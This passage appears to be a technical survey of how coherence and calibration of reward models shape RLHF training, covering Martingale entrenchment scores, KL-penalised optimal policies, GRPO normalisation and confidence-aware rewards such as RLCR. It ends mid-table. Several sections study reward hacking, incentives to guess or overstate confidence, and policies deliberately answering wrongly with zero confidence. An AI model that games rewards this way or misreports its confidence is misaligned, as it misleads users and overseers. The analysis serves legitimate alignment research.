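Coherence also applies to how beliefs change. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 70% chance of passing. Further thought might raise this to 90% or lower it to 50%, but the forecaster shouldn't expect it to rise on average. If they did, they should already give a higher number. Under this rule, called the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict which way a coherent reasoner's belief will change from the starting belief alone.

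He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test from this. A separate model, GPT-4o, reads a language model's reasoning and estimates the probability it supports at each step. The researchers then fit a straight line to the changes:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale score, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change the line doesn't explain. A coherent reasoner should score about 0. A score of 0.1 means a claim starting at 0.8 gains 0.06 more per step than one starting at 0.2. Positive scores indicate entrenchment, in which reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view.

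The tests covered six models, three system prompts and three tasks: forecasting events, discussing contested opinions from an online forum, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates can't easily explain the positive scores, because if GPT-4o overestimates a starting belief, the belief seems to fall afterwards, which lowers the score. The first steps may also express only part of a view the model already holds, so that the view seems to strengthen as the model explains it.

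In forecasting, larger violations were associated with worse Brier scores. Setups with a Martingale score near 0 had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, while those with a Martingale score around 0.04 had worse ones. This is a correlation between setups, but one intervention also supports the link. When the researchers told models to argue only for their existing view, reasoning brought them no closer to the truth. The researchers did not establish a link with accuracy for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are noisy. They also haven't systematically studied models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek-R1 was the least entrenched model they tested.

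Majority-vote training produces an extreme form of entrenchment. Suppose a policy's initial probabilities of answering "yes" to a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training to completion moves the probabilities above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. The Martingale score for this change is 0.5, even though the policy received no new evidence.

The Martingale score would be a risky training target by itself, because a model whose beliefs never change gets the ideal score of 0, however wrong those beliefs are. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* also found that training on one measure of truth-seeking rarely improved the others.

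### Can training on wrong answers help?

Training a model on its own majority answers can improve its scores on other problems even when those answers are wrong, which suggests that coherence does more than strengthen what the model already believes. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a policy this way on 32 maths problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers to those problems were all wrong, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems had gone up. In a smaller test, they trained on each of six problems separately, rewarding confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, and the answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right.

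Training did not correct the model's errors on the training problems. The two unseen problems were also favourable cases. When the researchers trained on those two directly, the response with the highest reward was usually right, even though the model's preferred answer was wrong at first. The model could already produce the right answer, and becoming more decisive in general was enough to make it prefer that answer. Better formatting could raise the competition scores in a similar way.

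Zuo and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained on agreement scored more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes on one set of competition problems. This would be impossible if training only strengthened each problem's initial majority answer. Improvement on some problems must have changed the majority answer on others. Training on agreement can therefore correct mistakes specific to a problem when skills the policy uses elsewhere lead to the right answer.

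A policy can also correct more of its mistakes if it checks its answers instead of counting them. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target such as 24. The policy wrote a solution and judged whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. A small Qwen model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, with no sign of the usual collapse. Checking that an expression equals 24 is much easier than finding one that does, so the policy could recognize its own wrong solutions.

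The same mistake can still affect both roles, as with DeepSeek's self-judging policy. A check on the coat problem should therefore make the policy multiply £40 by 1.2.

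## What does calibration of the reward change in training?

Calibration can affect training only if the policy responds to the size of a reward and not just its rank. It does under the objective from the first section, because the best policy turns gaps between scores directly into probabilities. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but is overconfident therefore leads training towards a different policy than a calibrated one would. However, some algorithms don't use all of this information, and a reward model calibrated on one set of responses can be badly calibrated on the next.

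### The policy that training aims for

With a drift penalty, the training objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the objective on one prompt equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

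The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the trained policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect. They consider this a flaw in the unpenalised objective, because a language model should produce varied text and the spread of its responses carries information about its uncertainty. They accept that some tasks, such as translation, may need only the single best output.

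The Bradley–Terry model makes the link to calibration explicit. It sets $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ equal to the odds that people prefer A to B, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose two responses to the coat problem both reach £48, but A is brief and B is long. The reference policy produces each of them half the time, and 60% of people prefer A. A calibrated reward model then scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. An overconfident one that predicts A is preferred with probability 0.9 scores it higher by 2.197. The table shows how often the best policy produces A.

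| Reward model's probability for A | λ = 5.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (calibrated) | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.9 (overconfident) | 60% | 90% | almost 100% |

Both reward models rank the pair the same way, so pairwise accuracy can't distinguish them. At λ = 1, training with the calibrated model produces a policy that matches people's preferences, while training with the overconfident one nearly eliminates the response that 40% of them prefer. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak for calibration to preserve variety, and training with even the calibrated model nearly eliminates that response.

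A developer may not want a policy to match the preferences. If B were the friendly but wrong answer of £50, such a policy would be wrong 40% of the time. A weak penalty would then be better, because the majority is right.

The table also shows that a stronger penalty can make up for overconfidence. Raising λ from 1 to 5.4 brings the overconfident model back to 60%, because multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant. Developers usually choose λ by trial and error, so they may correct this kind of miscalibration without noticing.

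No choice of λ can correct confidence that is wrong by different amounts on different prompts. In the earlier Brier score example, people prefer the first response 90% of the time if the second contains a plain mistake and 60% of the time if the two differ in tone. At λ = 1, a calibrated reward model leads to a policy that gives the first response 90% of the time for the first kind of pair and 60% for the second. A model that assigns 0.99 to both kinds leads to the same percentage for both at every λ, so the policy either keeps too many mistakes or loses too much variety in tone. Training therefore depends most on whether the *relative* sizes of the gaps are right.

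The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but it rarely does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a certain distance. Stopping early also limits how far an overconfident reward can push the policy, but the result then depends on the path training takes.

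### When only the order matters

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly. If its scores are an increasing function of the true reward, the best response still scores highest, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. The paper compares reward models with neural image and text classifiers, which are useful despite being overconfident. The Bradley–Terry loss also trains the model to get the probabilities right, which the paper describes as potentially harder than getting the order right.

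Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that learns to predict, for each response separately, whether an annotator chose or rejected it. Its raw output serves as the score. This needs no paired data and no Bradley–Terry assumption. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs that varied the language model, the amount of labelling noise and how pairs were chosen, and they recommend the classifier as a more flexible option.

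The argument holds for best-of-n sampling, which picks the top-scoring response and ignores the gaps between scores. It also holds for an unpenalised policy that can choose freely on every prompt, since its best choice is always the top-scoring response. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to such settings, namely sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, in which an agent makes a single choice in each situation.

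It fails for the penalised objective, as the worked example shows, and also when one habit affects many prompts. Suppose that a friendlier tone raises the true reward by 0.1 on nine prompts out of ten and lowers it by 2 on the tenth, where the user has had bad news. The tone lowers the true reward by 0.11 on average, so training should discourage it. A reward model that shrinks the drop on the tenth prompt to 0.5 still ranks every pair correctly, but it raises the tone's average effect to a gain of 0.04, so training encourages the tone. Such trade-offs arise constantly because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts.

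Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also respond to the size of the gaps between rewards, as explained in the earlier discussion of reward variance. The overconfident model from the table initially pushes the policy towards A more than five times as hard as the calibrated one does.

Standard GRPO, however, divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group of eight contains four copies of A and four of B, both reward models give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so the difference in their confidence disappears. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation $s$ also has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty's coefficient λ by $s$, so each prompt has its own penalty strength, which changes as the policy does.

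Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores but keeps their relative spacing. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, while scores of 0, 9 and 10 become −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The order is the same in both groups, but training discourages the middle response in the first and encourages it in the second. Sun and colleagues' condition doesn't guarantee the same training, even with this version of GRPO.

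### Honest doubt and fast learning

A calibrated reward model gives nearly equal scores when people are nearly evenly divided, and this slows learning. In the worked example, the overconfident model has 29 times the reward variance of the calibrated one. The minimum training time under Razin and colleagues' bound is about three times as long with the calibrated model.

A developer can get the same speed from a calibrated model. Multiplying both its scores and λ by 5.4 leaves the best policy unchanged and makes every gradient 5.4 times as large. Raising the learning rate has much the same effect. But a calibrated model can't provide equally fast learning on clear and doubtful pairs. With the two kinds of pair above, the gap for a plain mistake is 5.4 times the gap for a difference in tone, so training concentrates on the mistakes, which is usually an advantage.

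A reward model that gives 0.75 to every pair is perfectly calibrated over the two kinds together, but it loses that advantage. Its reward gap is 1.1 for both kinds, so training penalizes mistakes too little and an unpopular tone too much. To avoid this, a calibrated reward model also needs resolution, which here means giving different probabilities to the two kinds of pair.

Calibration conflicts with speed more seriously late in training, when most of the policy's responses are good and similar. Calibrated scores are then close together, and random variation between samples can outweigh the training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores strengthens the signal again, but it updates the policy as strongly for a group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 as for one with scores of 0.05 and 0.95. Letting the updates shrink is safer when the reward model can't distinguish the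 responses, because the policy would otherwise learn from a gap that is only noise.

Miscalibration does the most harm when predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues show that a small error in a probability $p$ becomes an error in the score gap roughly $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 widens the gap by 0.04, while the smaller change from 0.99 to 0.999 widens it by 2.3. At λ = 1, widening the gap by 2.3 makes the losing response ten times rarer. An error of 0.009 would barely change ECE, so a developer who plans to optimise strongly should check the most confident predictions separately.

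### How well calibrated are reward models?

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers plotted how often their reward models agreed with crowdworkers against the gap between the scores the models gave the two responses being compared. Models trained only on helpfulness followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The researchers inferred that a given rise in score should bring a predictable rise in how often people prefer the policy's responses, as long as the scores stayed within the tested range. This prediction became unreliable when training pushed scores far higher.

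The same models also made some very confident mistakes. On a separate set of test questions, they made the worst ones when comparing an honest "I don't know" with a polished answer that contained false details. In one case the model strongly preferred an explanation of American elections that gave the wrong number of electors. People had written that answer, so it differed from the model-written responses in the training data. Good average calibration on familiar responses didn't carry over to an unfamiliar kind of error.

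Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of more recent reward models on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark. They converted the scores of the four responses to each question into probabilities of being the best one, and compared these with how often each was the correct choice. Models with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for instructions with exact, checkable constraints. They suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in safety and staying on topic, whereas a small mistake can ruin an answer to a maths problem or an exact instruction.

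Some of this link arises because higher accuracy by itself reduces overconfidence. For example, if two reward models both give their top-ranked response a probability of 0.95, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, the second is less overconfident even though both are equally confident. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better calibration adds anything to accuracy. Thies and colleagues leave calibration's effect on fine-tuning to future work.

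Calibration also depends on what a score is taken to measure. Agnihotri and Kapoor passed the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scorer trained on 26 million preference pairs, through the logistic function and treated them as probabilities that a response was correct. The average probability was 0.90, but only 47% of the responses were correct. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, the format it was trained for, the same scorer had a better Brier score than the specialised judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing, after every method had been calibrated on 100 labels.

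#### Comparing scores across prompts

The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores does little harm in training. If every response to a prompt scores 10 points too high, $Z(x)$ cancels the error in the formula, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. But the zero point matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance to discard all training examples below some threshold.

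One remedy is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues favour this because these pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes annotators' choices more reliable. In their simplified model, with normally distributed quality, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. The comparisons would also give rewards for different prompts a common zero point, though people may struggle to say whether a poem is better than a solution to an equation.

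Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, gave the scale a fixed meaning instead. They took 186,000 responses from real conversations and had a language model classify each user's reaction on a scale from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model learned to predict the probability that a reaction would be above each level, and its score is the expected level:

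$$R=1+P(\text{level}>1)+P(\text{level}>2)+P(\text{level}>3)$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7 on any prompt. In tests that pooled many prompts, this score was significantly better than those of conventional reward models at predicting whether users reacted positively or negatively. These tests closely resemble the model's training task, which gives the model an advantage. Within a prompt, wider gaps between scores also went with higher accuracy.

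A scale based on users' reactions also reproduces their mistakes. Users often complained when an assistant had rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, a 4-billion-parameter version of their model favoured refusing on 28.5% of the unsafe test prompts, down from 90.4%, and favoured helping on 97.0% of the harmless ones, up from 72.0%. A few hundred labels therefore changed how readily the model preferred a refusal, and good calibration to the uncorrected reactions would have hidden the problem.

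The word "calibrated" has another meaning in *InfAlign*, a method for training policies that will later be used with procedures such as best-of-n sampling. A calibrated reward there is a response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. A reward of 0.9 means that the response outscores 90% of them, not that it has a 90% chance of being right. Ranks are easy to compare between prompts, but they don't show uncertainty. The best of many nearly identical responses gets a reward close to 1, just as the best of a widely varying group does.

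#### Favouring particular language models

Reward models can also systematically overrate a particular language model's responses. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many language models' responses to 805 prompts, then compared the average scores with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings. The scores and ratings generally agreed, but some language models, such as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored higher than others that people rated much higher.

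Developers had already optimised all the overrated models on preferences. This is a bad sign for RLHF, because it suggests that reward models may be least reliable on the kind of text that preference training produces.

To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues compare the win rate $\hat P$ that a reward model predicts for one language model against another with the win rate $P$ that their Arena ratings imply:

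$$\text{mismatch}=\frac{|\hat P-P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

If two language models have equal ratings and the reward model gives one of them a win rate of 80%, the mismatch is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For the Gemma model against GPT-4o mini, the five reward models had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.64.

Their correction adds a constant, in practice negative, to the overrated model's scores so that the predicted win rate matches the ratings. They then relabel 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels. The most biased reward model's accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after fine-tuning on unadjusted labels. The least biased reward model's accuracy hardly changed. A policy trained with DPO on the corrected rewards also did 2.4 percentage points better at following instructions than its starting model.

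The unadjusted control makes it likely that the correction itself caused the gain. But a single constant fixes only the average. It lowers the scores of excellent responses and merely flattering ones by the same amount, and any mistakes that the Arena's voters share remain in the target.

### Calibration while the policy changes

All these measurements used fixed responses, but RLHF keeps producing new ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training. Both work for FuturixAI, which built FxAI-DM, the judge they tested.

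FxAI-DM is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added component that outputs probabilities for a list of options. It reads a problem and a response, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct without seeing the answer key. The researchers averaged this over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then adjusted it with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}+b\big)$$

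This is Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a classifier. They fitted the parameters once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four older language models, and kept them fixed during training. For comparison, they used the original Qwen model as a judge and read off the probabilities it gave to the option letters. They used the same prompt, averaging and kind of recalibration for this judge.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on maths problems for 100 steps with each reward:

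| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | On-policy ECE | On-policy Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Original Qwen judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

FxAI-DM trained the policy as well as the answer key did, and the random-reward run shows that training alone explains little of the gain. FxAI-DM also remained calibrated on a policy it had never seen. Throughout the run, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, compared with 9 to 13 for the other judge. There was no sign of reward hacking, but the run lasted only 100 steps, and majority-vote training often collapsed only after several hundred.

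The experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better policy. The two judges' policies differed by 1.3 points, which is within the noise of a single run (p = 0.16). FxAI-DM was also better at ranking. When only one of eight answers was correct, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. Even a clear difference between the policies could therefore have come from better ranking. Isolating calibration would require two training runs with the same judge, one using its original probabilities and the other using probabilities distorted without changing their order.

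Two features of the set-up also limited how much either advantage could matter. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so there was little for a judge to distinguish. The penalty strength was also only 0.001. If training ran to completion, a reward just 0.01 higher than another response's would multiply a response's odds against it by 22,000. With a penalty this weak, rewards that rank responses the same way lead to almost the same final policy. Calibration could therefore affect only how the policy changed over the first 100 steps, and it could do so because the researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which preserved the scale of the probabilities.

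Agnihotri and Kapoor also argue that calibration makes the penalised objective a principled Bayesian update, but that would require a different reward. In Korbak and his co-authors' formula, the evidence is $e^{r/\lambda}$, so updating on the response being correct requires a reward of $\lambda\log p$, while this experiment used $p$. If two equally common responses have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being correct, the logarithmic reward leads to the first response 95% of the time at any λ. With $p$ as the reward, the share is 71% at λ = 1 and practically 100% at λ = 0.001.

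#### Why calibration failed on hard problems

The researchers then trained only on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. FxAI-DM became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. After 50 steps, the policy trained with FxAI-DM reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, a gap that is also within the noise.

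The likely cause is a change in how common correct answers are. Among the answers used for recalibration, 36% were correct. If a judge's evidence is equally informative in both settings, a drop to 17% means that a probability of 0.50 should fall to about 0.27, but the fixed parameters don't allow that adjustment. The same reasoning explains the opposite error, underconfidence, in the main experiment, where the policy solved most problems at least half the time.

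As a policy improves during RLHF, good responses become more common, so a reward model with fixed parameters should drift towards underconfidence even if the policy never learns to exploit it. A small number of new labels can reduce miscalibration. FxAI-DM was overconfident on programming problems, where answers it scored above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, and 100 new labels cut its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

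Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence for the narrow margin between the average rewards for correct answers (0.73) and wrong ones (0.41). But the reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for steps before the first error, so part of the narrowing was by design. Wrong answers made up 83% of the total, so if their average of 0.41 had come from the judge's probabilities alone, those probabilities would have averaged at least 0.34 across all answers instead of 0.28.

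Partial credit was more useful alongside the answer key. A reward of 1 for correct answers and partial credit for the rest reached 75.7%, the highest of the three, although not significantly. Between 42% and 51% of the groups contained no correct answer, and the policy would have learned nothing from them with the answer key alone.

### Matching a divided public

A single calibrated reward model can predict a 60–40 split in people's preferences, but at λ = 0.1 a policy trained on it still gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead use several weighted reward models and train a separate policy on each. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the reward models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A.

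Five equally weighted reward models, three favouring A and two favouring B, would be enough for the 60–40 split. A system that picks one of the five policies at random for each request would give A about 60% of the time, however strongly each policy had been optimised. The system could also show the user several policies' answers, or choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences.

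Such a group of reward models can represent Condorcet's cycle, which no single set of scores can. Three models with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are each coherent, and together they exactly reproduce the cycle's three two-to-one majorities: A over B, B over C and C over A.

In their formal definition, a group is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

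where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, $\hat p$ is the weight of the reward models that do, and the average is over prompts and pairs of the reference policy's responses. The main theorem says that a group with a number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough, however many people there are.

A simple version of the argument works like an opinion poll. Suppose we choose $k$ people at random and give each a reward model that ranks responses exactly as they do. For any pair, the share of the $k$ who prefer the first response estimates $p^*$ with an expected squared error of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The same limit holds when we average over all pairs, so at least one choice of $k$ people has an average squared error of at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward models, the root-mean-square gap between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ can therefore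 be kept to 10 percentage points or less.

The theorem shows only that a good group exists. It assumes that, for each person, some reward model can reproduce their preferences, which rules out cycles within any one person's preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated group is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every $p^*$ known, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

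In practice, they build the group one reward model at a time. Each new model learns from the errors the group still makes, and they then readjust all the weights. The labels have to record how many annotators chose each response, because the majority choice alone doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. On four datasets, groups of two to four small reward models had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The preferences in one of these datasets came from ten existing reward models, so that result is only weak evidence about disagreement between people.

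The comparison counts each reward model as one vote and ignores its confidence. By this measure, a single model has an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair even if it gives A a probability of exactly 0.6. Halpern and colleagues justify counting votes by arguing that the resulting policy depends largely on the order of the rewards. This is a good approximation when the penalty is weak. But at λ = 1, a single calibrated reward model would preserve the split just as well and need only one policy.

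A calibrated group might include a reward model with extreme views that most people reject. A developer can remove such outliers with a limited increase in calibration error, by a further theorem, but the guarantee is loose. In one setting with $\varepsilon=0.01$, outliers could hold up to half the weight, and the error after removing them is guaranteed only to be at most $(0.1+0.5)^2=0.36$, whereas splitting the weight evenly on every pair would never give an error above 0.25.

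A group of reward models, like a single one, can be calibrated on pairs but not on longer rankings. It could match people's preferences on every pair and still be wrong about which response they like best. To check, a developer would have to ask annotators to rank several responses or pick their favourite.

Halpern and colleagues don't recommend the method for every question. On highly contested or sensitive subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a faithful sample of public opinion. The method is also poorly suited to questions with a right answer. If 40% of people preferred the friendly explanation that the coat costs £50, a pairwise calibrated group would give 40% of its weight to reward models that prefer the wrong price.

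## How does the reward shape the confidence a model expresses?

A well-calibrated reward model can still train an overconfident policy. If labellers prefer answers that sound sure, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will train the policy to sound sure. Rewards based on an answer key give no credit for admitting doubt, so the policy loses nothing by guessing. Several newer rewards depend on the policy's confidence as well as its answer, and most of them have made policies much better calibrated with little change in accuracy.

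Researchers measure a policy's confidence in three ways: the number it states ("I am 90% sure"), the probability it gives to an answer option, and how often its sampled answers agree. A policy can be well calibrated on one measure and badly on another.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence for its own sake. They took responses from RewardBench, added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached random scores. In one test, they compared two identical copies of each response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. One of these models was ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as the ground truth in their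 experiments on reward variance. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models preferred the worse response far more often than they did without the scores.

Reward models' preference for high stated confidence probably starts with the labels. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalized from confident wording to high scores, or treated a confidence score of 9 out of 10 as a sign of quality.

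Policies show the same tendency. On a set of common-sense questions, models that had only imitated examples stated a wide range of confidence scores. After training with PPO or DPO, they mostly stated high ones.

Calibration error can fall even while this happens. When Llama3-8B reasoned step by step through school maths problems, PPO cut its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26 and its error rate from 45% to 26%. An ECE this close to the error rate means that the model expressed near-certainty almost every time, both before and after training, so it became more accurate without getting better at expressing doubt.

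Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence attached. It teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that labellers chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and then adjusts it:

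$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards. If the average is 1.0 and a response earns 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. If the response earns 0.5 instead, stating 90% lowers its reward to 0.1 and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

Both fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, gave better calibration than PPO with the uncorrected reward. On the maths problems, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 0.064 and raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Conversation quality hardly changed. PPO-M scored 8.05 out of 10, PPO-C 7.87 and ordinary PPO 8.00.

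PPO-M and PPO-C don't need an answer key, but they also don't train the policy to state a true probability. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the policy maximizes its reward by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0% otherwise. PPO-C also compares rewards across prompts, although the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt. PPO-M encourages high confidence in the chosen response even when both responses are wrong.

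### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Grading against an answer key removes the influence of labellers' preference for confident wording, but it still rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. If a grader awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. A random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

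Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Their argument is mainly about evaluations, where developers compete for high scores. But a verifiable reward scores answers the same way, so in reinforcement learning the incentive to guess directly shapes the policy's weights.

Pretraining has no such bias. Its loss is the logarithmic score, so any scaling of a group of the model's probabilities that improves calibration also lowers the loss. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

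As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$ points on average, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.75.

### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of letting the policy abstain, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have it state how likely its answer is to be right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward:

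$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The first term depends only on how good the answer is, and the second penalizes misreported confidence. If the policy gets a question right 30% of the time, a plain correctness reward averages 0.30 whatever confidence the policy states. The RLCR reward averages 0.09 if the policy states 30%, and about −0.39 (0.09 − 0.48) if it states 99%.

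The reward must also be higher for better answers, or the policy could increase its reward by being reliably wrong. Whether it is higher depends on the scoring rule. The table shows the average reward for a policy that always states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Plain reward | Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | Correctness and logarithmic score | Brier score alone |
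|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

RLCR's expected reward rises with the chance that the answer is right. With a logarithmic score instead, a policy whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Giving correctness more weight lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and grows too steeply near zero. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

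RLCR weights correctness and calibration equally, which is just enough to keep a deliberate mistake from earning more than an honest answer. If correctness counted half as much, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right would earn −0.06 on average, while a deliberate mistake given with zero confidence would earn 0. Rewarding calibration alone makes the problem worse, as the last column shows. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this kind could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose with zero confidence.

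Under RLCR, an honest policy's expected reward is the square of its chance of answering correctly, so it gains little from its first progress on a problem it can hardly ever solve. Raising that chance from 0% to 10% adds 0.10 to the plain reward but only 0.01 to RLCR's, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to RLCR's.

### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

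| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
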